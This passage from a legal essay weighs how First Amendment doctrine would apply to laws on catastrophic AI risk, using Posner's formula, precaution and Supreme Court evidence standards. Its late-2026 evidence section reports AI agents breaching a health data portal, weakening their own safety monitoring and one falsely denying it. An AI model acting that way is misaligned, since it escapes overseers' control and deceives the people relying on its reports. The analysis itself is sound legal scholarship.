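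Posner went further on speech in a later book on national security. According to Harcourt's review, he defended banning extremist speech as constitutional, though not yet as necessary. He also favoured punishing people, including journalists, who publish classified national security material.

Jed Rubenfeld, the law professor whom Posner was answering in 2002, rejected balancing altogether. In *Reply to Posner*, he argued that it turns judges into legislators who decide pure questions of policy. He would have judges ask what the government was trying to do. In Posner's summary of this position, the First Amendment forbids every regulation intended to limit the expression of opinion, whatever the consequences. The newspaper essay would then be protected without any argument about probabilities. The approach is less helpful with a paper that explains how to train a dangerous system, because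 the government could say that it only wanted to stop readers from building the system and didn't care about the scientist's opinions.

### Better safe than sorry?

Environmental law offers another way to deal with dangers of unknown probability, called the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes several versions, including the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A legislature that applied this to speech could restrict an AI paper before the science is settled. *Brandenburg* puts the burden on the government instead, so the speaker goes free when the link between the speech and the harm is uncertain.

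Schauer (2009), in *Is It Better to Be Safe than Sorry?*, treats most free speech disputes as disputes about causes. In some, the cause is not in doubt. A cross burning next to a black family's home plainly frightens them, so the only question is whether the law may punish it. In others, the main question is causation, such as whether publishing bomb instructions makes bombings more likely. Schauer also distinguishes the effect of one act of speech from the effect of a whole class of such acts, which greatly affects the arithmetic. A million essays that each added a one-in-a-billion risk would together add about 0.1%, the figure in the example about banned research. A legislature looking at the whole class would see an $80 trillion problem, while a judge looking at one essayist would see an effect too small to detect.

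Sunstein has written both for and against precaution, mostly about regulating environmental and other physical risks. In *Precautions & nature*, he argues that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent because, as he explains in *Laws of Fear*, precautions create dangers of their own. He would replace the principle partly with a narrow one for the most serious risks. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defends special precautions against worst cases because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and because politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. He also distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot.

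His reasons support spending money on AI safety, or even limiting training runs, better than they support censorship. Critics of a safety measure may be the ones who notice that it creates a new danger. If the government silences them as a precaution, it loses one way to find out which precautions work.

### Could error costs repair the formula?

Posner included E to keep the formula from approving too much censorship. Hammer considers it one of the model's strengths and thinks that weighting it heavily could justify broad protection even for speech of little value. Judges are part of the government whose critics they judge, and Posner himself thought the law's methods of proof "seem pretty hopeless" for difficult questions of political or scientific truth.

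If E is an ordinary cost, such as lawyers' fees or the loss of some harmless articles, it is negligible next to $33 trillion. To matter, E has to include the possibility that censorship makes the catastrophe more likely. Suppose officials are right six times in ten about which essays increase the risk, and the essays they misjudge would have reduced it by the same amount. The expected benefit of suppressing an essay then falls from $80 million to $16 million. If officials are right only half the time, it falls to zero.

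This is the most promising repair within the formula, because it counts the value of warnings and criticism on the same scale as the feared harm. But it weakens the case for censorship only to the extent that judges accept that officials cannot tell helpful speech from harmful speech. A government confident in its experts would put their accuracy at nine in ten, and the resulting $64 million would still be far more than most essays are worth. The repair works best for political argument, where officials have poor foresight and an interest in the result, and less well for a tested recipe for a virus, which experts can assess with much more confidence.

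### Does it matter that extinction is irreversible?

When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they can act now to keep open the chance of preventing it later. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, calls this buying an "option", as an investor pays for a right they may never use. A government could do this for AI by keeping track of large data centres and ensuring it could shut them down quickly. Neither measure requires the government to stop anyone from publishing an essay.

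Delaying some publications would keep options open, because a government can lift a six-month embargo at any time, but nobody can recall model weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. This irreversibility is a reason to treat releasing a dangerous file differently from expressing an opinion, which people can answer and later abandon. But even a temporary ban on speech can do lasting damage. Critics who are silenced while Congress considers a bill cannot get back their chance to influence the vote, and an embargo on research may keep outsiders from discovering that the danger was imaginary.

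Irreversibility also does not raise P, because it does not make an essay any more likely to lead to extinction. The example above already accounted for the severity of the loss by valuing extinction at $80 quadrillion.

### A minimum probability

A simpler fix is to ignore dangers below some level of probability, however large they are. Masur argues in *Probability Thresholds* (2007) that the Supreme Court already does this when free speech conflicts with national security, although scholars and lower courts have generally thought such cases call for cost-benefit analysis. He defends a threshold because the government has information its opponents lack, which lets it overstate a threat, and because judges, like other people without training in risk, tend to overestimate very unlikely but frightening dangers.

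Both reasons apply strongly to AI. A government may rely on classified tests that a defendant cannot see, and human extinction is about as frightening as a danger can be. If courts ignored risks below 1% (another invented figure), they would dismiss the case against the newspaper essay immediately, without having to decide whether the essay was worth $80 million.

But a fixed threshold can seem callous, since a 1% threshold would ignore a 0.5% chance of killing eight billion people, which amounts to forty million expected deaths. A court could also uphold or strike down a law depending on whether it examined one paper or a thousand. The threshold makes more sense if it applies to the probability that the *restricted speech* will cause the catastrophe, as P does in Posner's equation. A person can believe that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still agree that no newspaper essay has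 close to a 1% chance of causing that, although running a dangerous system might.

Masur's threshold is an interpretation of the Supreme Court's decisions, and the Court has never announced a percentage. *Brandenburg* sets a kind of threshold by requiring that lawbreaking be likely, but it applies only to advocacy. *Humanitarian Law Project*, decided three years after Masur's article, fits his account poorly because the government won without showing how likely the forbidden teaching was to contribute to an attack. A court that wanted to require a minimum probability for laws about AI would therefore have to develop the rule further.

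### Designing the rule for frightened times

Blasi (1985) argues in *The Pathological Perspective* that courts should choose free speech rules with the worst periods in mind, when people are least tolerant of unorthodox ideas and governments are most able to stifle dissent. He sees the speech and press clauses as mainly preserving what a society already has. Other clauses may do the most good in idealistic times, so he does not recommend this approach for the whole Constitution.

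His argument counts against all the repairs that rely on estimates. A panicked judge could apply Posner's equation faithfully and still censor people, by overestimating P and undervaluing the speech. *Dennis* shows how this can happen, since the justices treated the tense state of the world as evidence of what eleven party leaders might bring about. *Brandenburg* is harder to misuse this way because it requires a judge to identify a specific crime that is about to happen.

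Rigid rules also have drawbacks. In the usual history, frightened citizens demand repression. *Libertarian Panics* (Vermeule, 2005) argues that the same psychology can make people mistake a justified security measure for an attack on their freedom. If a real AI danger arose during such a panic, a doctrine designed to prevent censorship would also obstruct justified regulation.

That resistance would do little harm where officials could limit training runs or inspect data centres instead, but far more where publication is the last step anyone can stop, as it might be with working instructions for a pandemic virus.

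## How much proof does a court demand of a harm that has not happened?

The Supreme Court has several rules for deciding whether to believe in a future danger. Some allow a legislature to act on a sensible forecast, while under others the government loses whenever the evidence is unclear. Kogan thinks the danger from AI is too speculative to justify much regulation.

Kogan argues that in many important cases the output of a sophisticated AI system is protected speech, and that such systems are unlikely to present enough risk to justify regulation that would otherwise be unconstitutional. He therefore considers regulators' growing interest in extinction "minimally actionable", meaning they can lawfully do little about it. He welcomes this result because he expects a First Amendment that blocks unnecessary rules against speculative risks to help the United States benefit from new technology.

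Salib would reject Kogan's first step, since he denies that AI outputs have full protection. Barthold, who shares Kogan's view of outputs, describes alarm about AI as the latest in a long line of panics over communications technology. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* accepts that outputs or algorithms may have some protection but argues that this leaves room for regulation. Even if outputs are fully protected, Kogan's argument still depends on his claim about risk. That claim is partly about AI, and the events of 2026 have made this part easier to check. It is also partly about how much proof the law requires.

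The Supreme Court's requirements have varied a great deal.

| Case | What the law did | What the government feared | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown* (2011) | Banned sales of violent video games to minors | Aggression in children | Strict scrutiny | Government lost, 7–2 |
| *Turner* (1994 and 1997) | Made cable companies carry local television stations | Decline of local broadcasting | Intermediate scrutiny | Government won, 5–4, after a second round of evidence |
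| *Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) | Banned support, including teaching, for listed terrorist groups | More terrorism | Stricter than intermediate, with deference on national security | Government won, 6–3 |
| *TikTok* (2025) | Required a Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market | Chinese collection of Americans' data | Intermediate scrutiny, with deference on national security | Government won, 9–0 |
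| *Paxton* (2025) | Required age checks on pornographic websites | Children seeing pornography | Intermediate scrutiny | Government won, 6–3 |

### Strict scrutiny and unclear evidence

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of especially violent video games to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. The games industry sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the law in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted games for their content. That standard required California to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was actually necessary to solve it.

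The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to children. It argued that it did not need to, because legislators could predict the link from competing psychological studies. Scalia replied that the precedent allowing such predictions had applied intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny the state "bears the risk of uncertainty", and "ambiguous proof will not suffice". A state will therefore lose if it concedes that it has no experimental proof of causation and offers mixed studies instead, though Scalia did not say that every content-based law needs such proof.

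California's studies were poor in any case. Most of them found a correlation but could not show what caused it. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main expert conceded that researchers had found the same effects in children who watched Bugs Bunny, yet California did not restrict cartoons. Its law would also have let a child have any of these games if a parent, aunt or uncle approved. Scalia thought no legislature would treat a serious danger this way.

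California also had trouble explaining why milder measures would fail. The industry already rated its games and encouraged shops not to sell the most violent ones to children. About 20% of under-17s could still buy games with a "mature" rating, but Scalia wrote that the state had no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced".

Scalia recalled earlier campaigns against dime novels, films and comic books, much as Barthold does when discussing AI. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that California's law was invalid, because its wording was too vague, but he objected to this reasoning. He warned judges not to assume that a new technology is basically the same as a familiar one, and not to dismiss legislators who may understand it better. His warning has more force for AI than it had for video games, because AI, unlike a comic book, can be used to break into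 a company's computers.

### Acting on a forecast

In 1992 Congress required larger cable systems to set aside up to a third of their channels for local commercial television stations, because it feared that cable companies would drop these stations, which competed with them for advertising. The rule applied regardless of what the stations broadcast, so it faced intermediate scrutiny. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a plurality of four justices that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will relieve them in a direct and material way. Congress had held three years of hearings, but the Supreme Court sent the case back for more evidence.

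The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1997, after another eighteen months of fact-finding had produced a record of tens of thousands of pages. By the time Congress acted, cable systems had dropped 1,261 stations for at least a year. But while cable companies had been free to drop stations, only 31 stations had gone off the air and 263 new ones had opened. Kennedy thought Congress could still reasonably expect a decline, and wrote that it was "under no obligation to wait until the entire harm occurs". A court had to ask whether the forecast was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if the judges would have predicted something else.

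Any government lawyer defending an AI law will quote that phrase, but the word "entire" limits its use. Cable companies had already dropped many stations, and some of the stations had gone bankrupt, so Congress was predicting more of a harm that was under way. Nobody can similarly point to a part of human extinction that has already happened. The government would have to persuade a court that today's smaller accidents belong to a trend that could end in extinction.

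The 1997 decision also relied on evidence that the two sides had gathered after Congress passed the law. Such evidence would matter a good deal in a lawsuit over an AI statute, which could last for years while the technology changed quickly. The government could add new incidents to its case as they happened, and a developer could add evidence that the predicted disasters had not occurred.

### Deference on national security

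The plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* wanted to teach peaceful methods to the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka. Everyone in the case agreed that fighting terrorism was an objective of the highest order, but they disagreed about whether such lessons would help terrorists. Congress had found that any contribution to such a group helps its crimes, and an official's affidavit supported the finding. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted the finding, reasoning that outside help frees a group's resources for violence and lends it legitimacy, which helps it recruit members and raise money for attacks.

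Justia's *Material Support of Terrorist Organizations* concludes from *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* that courts owe the government deference on national security even without extensive concrete evidence. A FindLaw commentary argues that the government's claim lacked empirical support and that the decision retreated from decades of First Amendment law. A year later, California lost *Brown* even though its argument relied on a shorter chain of causes, from a video game to a child's behaviour. The subject of a law clearly affects how much proof the justices want.

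The danger in *Humanitarian Law Project* already existed, though. The PKK's insurgency had cost more than 22,000 lives, and a Tamil Tiger truck bomb had killed 100 people in Colombo in 1996. The only prediction was about what the teaching would add to that danger. The law also covered only support that people coordinated with a group they knew to be a terrorist organisation, so they could still praise either group independently.

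*TikTok v. Garland* depended more on prediction. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand data on the app's American users because China had better ways to get such information. The justices answered that even if China had not yet used TikTok this way, Congress could reasonably infer that it might, because China had spent years collecting data on Americans and Chinese law could force the company to cooperate. The ABA Journal notes that the justices tied their deference to the national security setting. They also applied intermediate scrutiny, which allowed them to reject the milder remedies TikTok proposed, such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing.

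After the ruling, the president repeatedly put off enforcing the law until a deal moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture with majority-American ownership. Those delays are hard to reconcile with the claim that the app was too dangerous to leave under Chinese control, but they came too late to affect the case.

A lawyer for an AI company would stress that the justices emphasised the "inherent narrowness" of their decision and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. The justices relied on the public record and ignored the classified evidence that the government had filed. Justice Neil Gorsuch approved of this because a party cannot rebut evidence it is not allowed to see. An agency that wanted to rely on secret tests of a model's ability to design weapons would face the same objection.

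Gorsuch also doubted that the TikTok law was content-neutral, but he voted to uphold it because he thought it served a compelling interest and because officials had spent years exploring alternatives before abandoning them. His opinion suggests that a law based on a forecast can sometimes meet a standard close to strict scrutiny if the government has seriously explored alternatives first.

### How the choice of test changes the proof

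*Brown* and *Paxton* both concerned state laws meant to protect children from unsuitable material. California lost in *Brown* largely because its studies were weak. Texas won in *Paxton* without having to offer similar proof that pornography harms children, because states have long had the power to keep it from them. In *Brown*, Scalia recalled that the Court had upheld an older law restricting children's access to such material because the legislature's belief in the harm "was not irrational".

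The majority in *Paxton* treated the age checks as an exercise of that existing power and as only an incidental burden on adults' speech. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion said that laws almost never survive strict scrutiny in practice, so it is the wrong test for rules that people have traditionally accepted. Justice Elena Kagan dissented because she thought strict scrutiny plainly applied to a law that burdened adults' access to protected speech because of its content (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*). She allowed that Texas might still pass that test.

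Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton Is Narrow*, warns against reading too much into the decision. Applying it to chatbots would be a stretch, since no state has a long history of controlling what machines may tell adults about chemistry. Governments do have a long history of controlling explosives and dangerous pathogens, and their lawyers would present a limit on AI models as a small extension of those controls. If a court agreed, the government would need a record like the one in *Turner*. Otherwise, the same evidence would have to satisfy the strict scrutiny applied in *Brown*.

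### The evidence in late 2026

The best evidence of loss of control comes from OpenAI. By 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

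On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covers in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it now trains such models without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

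These are a company's statements about its own products, so the company would find them hard to dispute in court, but they are weaker evidence against its competitors. A judge also cannot tell from the figure of nineteen how many times OpenAI's agents ran without trouble. The number of reports could rise because agents are behaving worse or because the company is looking harder for problems.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* announced stricter safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it could not rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. For hacking, by contrast, the companies have reported actual attacks. Anthropic said in November 2025 that a group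 it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them.

Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. The update reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

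The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047.

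Some of the gap may exist because the two groups were predicting different milestones and because the Institute polled its panel in April and May, before most of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed. For a court, the more important limitation is that both forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, and neither gives a probability that it will kill anyone.

### Proving a danger of misuse

People have already used chemical and biological weapons to kill strangers. The Aum Shinrikyo cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. The dispute is over how much a chatbot would add to the risk of such attacks.

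If a law forbade chatbots to explain certain laboratory methods and a court applied strict scrutiny, a company's statement that it could not rule out a danger would be close to the kind of ambiguous proof that failed in *Brown*. The government would do better with a controlled trial. In an invented example, 20 volunteers work with the model and 20 with only the internet, and five people in the first group and two in the second manage to grow a harmless virus. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still arise by chance about one time in five.

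A judge applying *Brown* could call that result ambiguous, while one applying *Turner* could accept it as part of a substantial record, together with virologists' testimony and the companies' own warnings. If the trial had 200 people in each group and the same success rates, luck would be a very poor explanation for the difference, and the government would have a serious case even under strict scrutiny.

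The developer would reply that growing a harmless virus is not an attack, just as a child who writes "explode" has not hit anyone. But the volunteers would have done most of what an attacker needs to do, so their success would be far better evidence than how a child fills in a missing letter. Researchers could not run the more direct experiment of handing out the model and counting the attacks, and *Brown* does not clearly require it. Scalia complained that California's studies did not prove that games make children act aggressively, and he said that such proof "would at least be a beginning".

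A comparison group would also help answer the objection that the law leaves books and websites alone, because it would show how much the model adds to them. The government would find the objection harder to answer if anyone could download an equally capable foreign model. If volunteers did just as well with that model, a limit on American chatbots might restrict a great deal of speech while preventing very little harm.

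The government would then have to show why milder measures, such as identity checks, monitoring of suspicious accounts and screening of DNA orders, would not be enough. Scalia could dismiss the last few percentage points of effectiveness when the issue was teenagers buying video games. But if milder measures stopped 95% of serious attempts to make a pandemic virus, the other 5% could still kill millions of people. A court could weigh that risk without adopting the *Dennis* formula, provided it first required proof that the danger was real and that the model contributed to it.

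The government would probably win on this record under intermediate scrutiny, which might apply to a law on releasing model weights. Congress could reasonably infer from past attacks, the companies' warnings and even modest trial results that more capable models will help some attackers. The government would still have to show that it had not ignored an obvious alternative. Massachusetts lost *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) partly because it had not considered milder measures that worked elsewhere, though the justices distinguished that case in *TikTok*.

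Deference on national security would make the government's task easier still, particularly for a federal law about biological weapons. *Humanitarian Law Project* shows that the Supreme Court will accept an indirect causal chain in a national security case. But the teachers in that case knew that they were helping terrorist groups, whereas a limit on chatbots would affect every student who asked about viruses. State legislatures would also benefit less, because the justices deferred to Congress and the executive branch for their role in foreign affairs, which a state like California does not have.

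Hacking is the form of misuse with the best-documented harm, and the involvement of a foreign state makes it more like *TikTok*. But these attacks have so far been expensive crimes rather than catastrophes, so they support a law against AI-assisted hacking much better than they support a catastrophic-risk argument.

### Proving a danger of loss of control

Small failures to control AI are well documented, but a disastrous loss of control has no precedent. Much would therefore depend on how the government described the harm.

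If the government said that AI agents break into other people's computers and interfere with their own monitoring, it could prove this from OpenAI's disclosures. If it said that AI threatens human survival, it would also have to predict that systems will become much more capable, that some will keep acting against their makers' wishes, that companies will fail to contain them, and that nobody will be able to reverse the result. If each prediction had a 70% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were right would be about 24%. Many people would think a 24% risk of extinction justified drastic action, but a judge who wanted proof of an "actual problem" could say that the government's account was probably wrong.

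The narrower description also has a disadvantage. A record of escapes and break-ins supports rules that address them, such as requirements for isolated test computers and reliable ways to shut a system down. It gives much weaker support to a ban on publishing research or discussing how to build more capable systems. An essay or a chatbot's answer is usually several causal steps away from an escaped agent, so the causal link is weakest for the laws that restrict the most speech.

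Most measures against loss of control would concern how companies train and run their systems, and a court would judge many of them under intermediate scrutiny or a weaker test. *Turner* would then be very useful to the government. James Quello, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, had warned Congress that the dropped stations were "the tip of the iceberg", and Kennedy repeated the phrase when he upheld the law. Officials would argue that OpenAI's 19 cases are also the tip of the iceberg.

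The developer would answer that a dropped station and a bankrupt one suffer the same kind of harm in different degrees, while an agent that breaches a data portal may be nothing like one that could seize power. The objection is fair, and the government could not answer it with the incidents alone. It would need experts to explain why the same weaknesses in training would produce worse behaviour in stronger systems. A court would probably accept a reasonable explanation in support of a modest rule on testing or containment, which burdens little speech. It should demand a stronger one before upholding a measure that took chatbots away from millions of users.

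The disagreement between forecasters would also count differently under each test. In 1997 Kennedy deferred to Congress when the evidence conflicted, including on economic predictions. Under that approach, Congress could prefer the AI Futures Project's dates to the Forecasting Research Institute's. Under strict scrutiny, the same conflict would count against the government. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in *Brown*, had collected studies on both sides and would have upheld California's law. Scalia pointed out that Breyer could not say whether the studies on his side were right.

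OpenAI's pause would help both parties. The government could cite it as an admission that containment had failed badly enough to halt the company's most important work. The company could compare its new controls to the video-game ratings in *Brown* and argue that voluntary measures had already dealt with the problem. But a company can abandon its controls when a competitor gets ahead, which weakens the comparison. If the government could show that AI companies were relaxing their safeguards under commercial pressure, it would have a much stronger reply than California, which never showed that the game ratings were about to collapse.

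The government would find it harder to obtain national security deference here than in a misuse case. *Humanitarian Law Project* and *TikTok* both involved foreign enemies, and the justices deferred partly because information about such threats can be hard to get. A runaway American system is not a foreign power, and American companies hold most of the relevant information, which officials could demand to see. Judges also do not accept every claim of a security threat. In 2026 they divided over the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic was a risk. The government could still argue that the effects of a new technology are hard to assess even with full access, which is true of systems whose makers cannot explain their behaviour.

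### Is the risk still speculative?

Since Kogan published his article in March 2025, OpenAI has documented several agents that evaded their restrictions. If loss of control includes such evasion, it is now much harder to call it speculative. Criminal and state hackers have also used AI in attacks. A lawyer would be wrong to tell a court in late 2026 that these dangers exist only in theory.

His argument is stronger on extinction. Nobody has shown that a present system could cause it, and forecasters differ by more than twenty years on when far more capable systems will arrive. The evidence about biological weapons falls in between. It is strong enough to support a reasonable prediction but perhaps not yet strong enough to meet the standard in *Brown*, though a few large, well-run trials could change that quickly.

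Outside strict scrutiny, calling a risk speculative is also a weaker objection to a law than Kogan needs, as *TikTok* shows. His argument is therefore strongest against laws that restrict what chatbots may say, which is also where he says First Amendment protection applies. The new evidence is mostly about what AI agents do, so it adds little to the case for restricting what chatbots say.

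## May the government stop AI systems from giving instructions for mass harm?

Few people would defend a chatbot's answer as a contribution to public debate if it gave a terrorist usable help in making a biological weapon or hacking hospitals to shut them down. A legislature has a better reason to forbid such help than almost anything else a chatbot might write. But such help is usually not incitement, because it urges nobody to act and attacks on this scale take a long time to prepare. If chatbot answers are protected speech, which courts have not settled, the government needs another ground for a ban.

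In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), Volokh argues that imminence is the wrong test for instructions. One reason to protect advocacy when harm is not imminent is that others have time to argue against it, but instructions help people who are already planning a crime and don't need persuading. Information about building a sophisticated bomb is at least as dangerous months before the bombing as the day before.

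The Supreme Court has never squarely decided when the government may punish instructions for crime. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed this out in 2002, and lower courts have disagreed with one another. Federal appeals courts have denied protection to people who intentionally helped others make drugs or evade taxes. But in two other cases, they applied the *Brandenburg* test to advice about tax evasion and gang activity and protected it.

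### Speech that is part of a crime

In the 1940s a union of ice pedlars in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler to get it to stop selling ice to non-union pedlars. Missouri law made it a crime for the wholesaler to agree, so the union was pressing it to break the law. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing because the First Amendment does not protect speech used as "an integral part" of a crime. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception*, the Court did not cite *Giboney* between 1991 and 2005 but has revived it since. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), for example, the justices relied on it when they said that offers to make illegal deals have no First Amendment protection.

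Almost any speech can look like part of a crime if a prosecutor describes the crime broadly enough. In an essay that The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted in January 2026, the law professor Ronald Krotoszynski warns against relying on the label a prosecutor gives the crime. He would require courts to look for serious social harm in every prosecution for speech, whether the charge is incitement, solicitation or something else.

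In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court also refused to let the label "conduct" determine how much protection speech receives. The lower courts had called Kaley Chiles's conversations with her clients "professional conduct" and applied rational-basis review. Justice Gorsuch replied that a government could use the same argument against teaching or protesting, since both are activities. He compared her to Paul Cohen, whom California had prosecuted for disturbing the peace because he wore a jacket with an obscene anti-draft slogan in a courthouse. People often disturb the peace by brawling, but Cohen's only "conduct" was displaying his message.

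The opinion leaves two ways for a law that restricts speech along with conduct to avoid strict scrutiny. First, the law may restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content. This is little use to a government worried about weapon instructions, because their content makes them dangerous. Second, the law may restrict speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct. This is more promising because building a biological weapon is unlawful, whereas Chiles's clients could lawfully try to change their own behaviour.

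A chatbot's advice to someone who is assembling a weapon also has the close causal connection to a crime that the justices required, but the same advice to a student writing an essay does not. *Giboney* therefore gives much stronger support to a law against helping people who are planning an attack than to a law limiting what a chatbot may tell everyone.

### Aiding and abetting

Anyone who knowingly helps a burglar get past a lock can be guilty of aiding and abetting, even if they help only with words. The best-known attempt to apply this idea to published instructions is the Fourth Circuit's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In 1993 a hired killer in Maryland murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse after studying a mail-order book called *Hit Man*. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court ruled that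 the First Amendment did not bar the suit. The judges held that *Brandenburg* did not protect the book because it went beyond abstract teaching and prepared people to commit murder. Paladin settled before trial.

To get an early ruling on its constitutional defence, Paladin conceded that it had intended the book to train professional murderers, which a summary from Oxford University Press calls surprising. No AI company would concede anything similar. Volokh also rejects the court's view that the book was useful only to killers. He thinks most of its readers were probably curious or wanted a vicarious thrill.

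The Supreme Court made intent central in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Hansen had taken nearly $2 million from non-citizens by falsely promising them citizenship through adult adoption. Prosecutors charged him under a law against encouraging people to live in the country illegally. An appeals court thought the law could punish a grandmother who told her undocumented grandchild to stay. The justices upheld the law by reading "encourages or induces" to cover only criminal solicitation and facilitation. Both require an intent to bring about a particular unlawful act, and the First Amendment does not protect speech with that intent.

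*Hansen* would let Congress punish someone who deliberately uses a chatbot to write a weapon manual for a terrorist. It gives little support for punishing a company that sells a general-purpose model and doesn't want terrorists to use it. Sellers of metal-cutting equipment have generally been liable only when they knew that a particular buyer planned a break-in, so Volokh thinks applying this kind of liability to information offered to the public would greatly expand it.

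Two later Supreme Court decisions support him, although neither was decided on First Amendment grounds. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub accused social media companies of aiding the Islamic State, which had used their platforms to recruit. The Court unanimously held that knowing the group was among their users did not make the companies liable. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), it rejected a similar claim that American gun makers had aided traffickers by supplying dealers they knew to be careless. An AI company that knows only that some of its millions of users are malicious looks much like these defendants.

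The company's position changes if its staff learn that a particular user is planning an attack. They would then have the kind of knowledge required to hold the metal-cutter's seller responsible, and could hardly let the chatbot keep helping that user.

### The federal law against teaching people to make weapons

Congress has already restricted some instructions for mass harm through 18 U.S.C. § 842(p). The law forbids teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one (Congressional Research Service, *Bomb-Making Online*, 2003).

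The bill took three Congresses to pass, partly because of First Amendment concerns. A Justice Department report helped it pass by finding that terrorists' "cookbooks" were readily available, including on the internet. Although this availability raises the question of what the law would achieve, Congress did not have to show that each recipe added to the danger, because the law punishes people who share instructions only if they intend to help with violence or know that they are doing so. In 2002, for instance, a website operator pleaded guilty to distributing explosives information with that intent.

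These mental states make section 842(p) relatively easy to defend and also limit its use against AI companies. A company may fear that one of its users will commit a massacre, but it does not intend one, and in most cases it does not know what any particular user wants. If a user tells the chatbot that he plans to poison a city, the software processes the message, but it may be that no person reads it until afterwards. A court would have to read "knowing" very broadly to convict on that basis.

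Congress could close part of the gap by punishing companies that recklessly ignore warnings about a particular user. Volokh would allow punishment when instructions go to particular people and the speaker is at least reckless about their criminal plans. He would not punish mere negligence, because fear of being punished for an honest mistake would deter people from giving useful information.

The same problem of intent arises with computer attacks, which section 842(p) does not cover. A person who publicises a security flaw may want the company to fix it. Prosecutors once won a conviction against Bret McDanel under the federal hacking law for telling an email company's customers about a flaw in its system. They later asked the appeals court to reverse the conviction, conceding that they had not shown at trial that he meant to help anyone break in.

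### The same answer for a student and a terrorist

McDanel's case involved what Volokh calls dual-use speech. A description of a security flaw helps both the engineer who repairs it and the criminal who exploits it. In 2001 scientists reported that they had made a mousepox virus that could defeat a vaccine. Their paper advanced research and warned governments about a threat, but also made the threat worse. Citizens sometimes need technical details to argue about policy, such as which laboratory supplies the government should restrict.

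Strict scrutiny does not resolve this difficulty, because the Supreme Court has applied it in two ways. One line of cases forbids the government from suppressing lawful uses of speech to prevent harmful ones. Cities cannot ban leafleting to prevent litter, and Congress could not ban computer-generated images of child sexual abuse merely because some adults might use them to seduce children. But in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Court upheld a ban on all campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, even though most campaigners do not intimidate anyone. Four justices applied strict scrutiny and accepted the ban because no narrower rule would have worked.

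If 10,000 students and one terrorist ask a chatbot about the same laboratory method, the leafleting cases generally require the government to leave the students alone, even if that means the terrorist gets an answer. Under *Burson*, the government may stop the chatbot from answering anyone if it has no effective way to tell the terrorist from the students. A judge has to choose between these approaches before using the "least restrictive means" test to decide the case.

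Volokh would instead create an exception to the First Amendment for speech that substantially helps people commit crimes, but only if one of these conditions also holds:

- The speaker gives the information to a few people whom he knows to be likely criminals.
- The information has almost no lawful use, as with a list of stolen passwords.
- The information could help cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack that kills tens of thousands of people at once.

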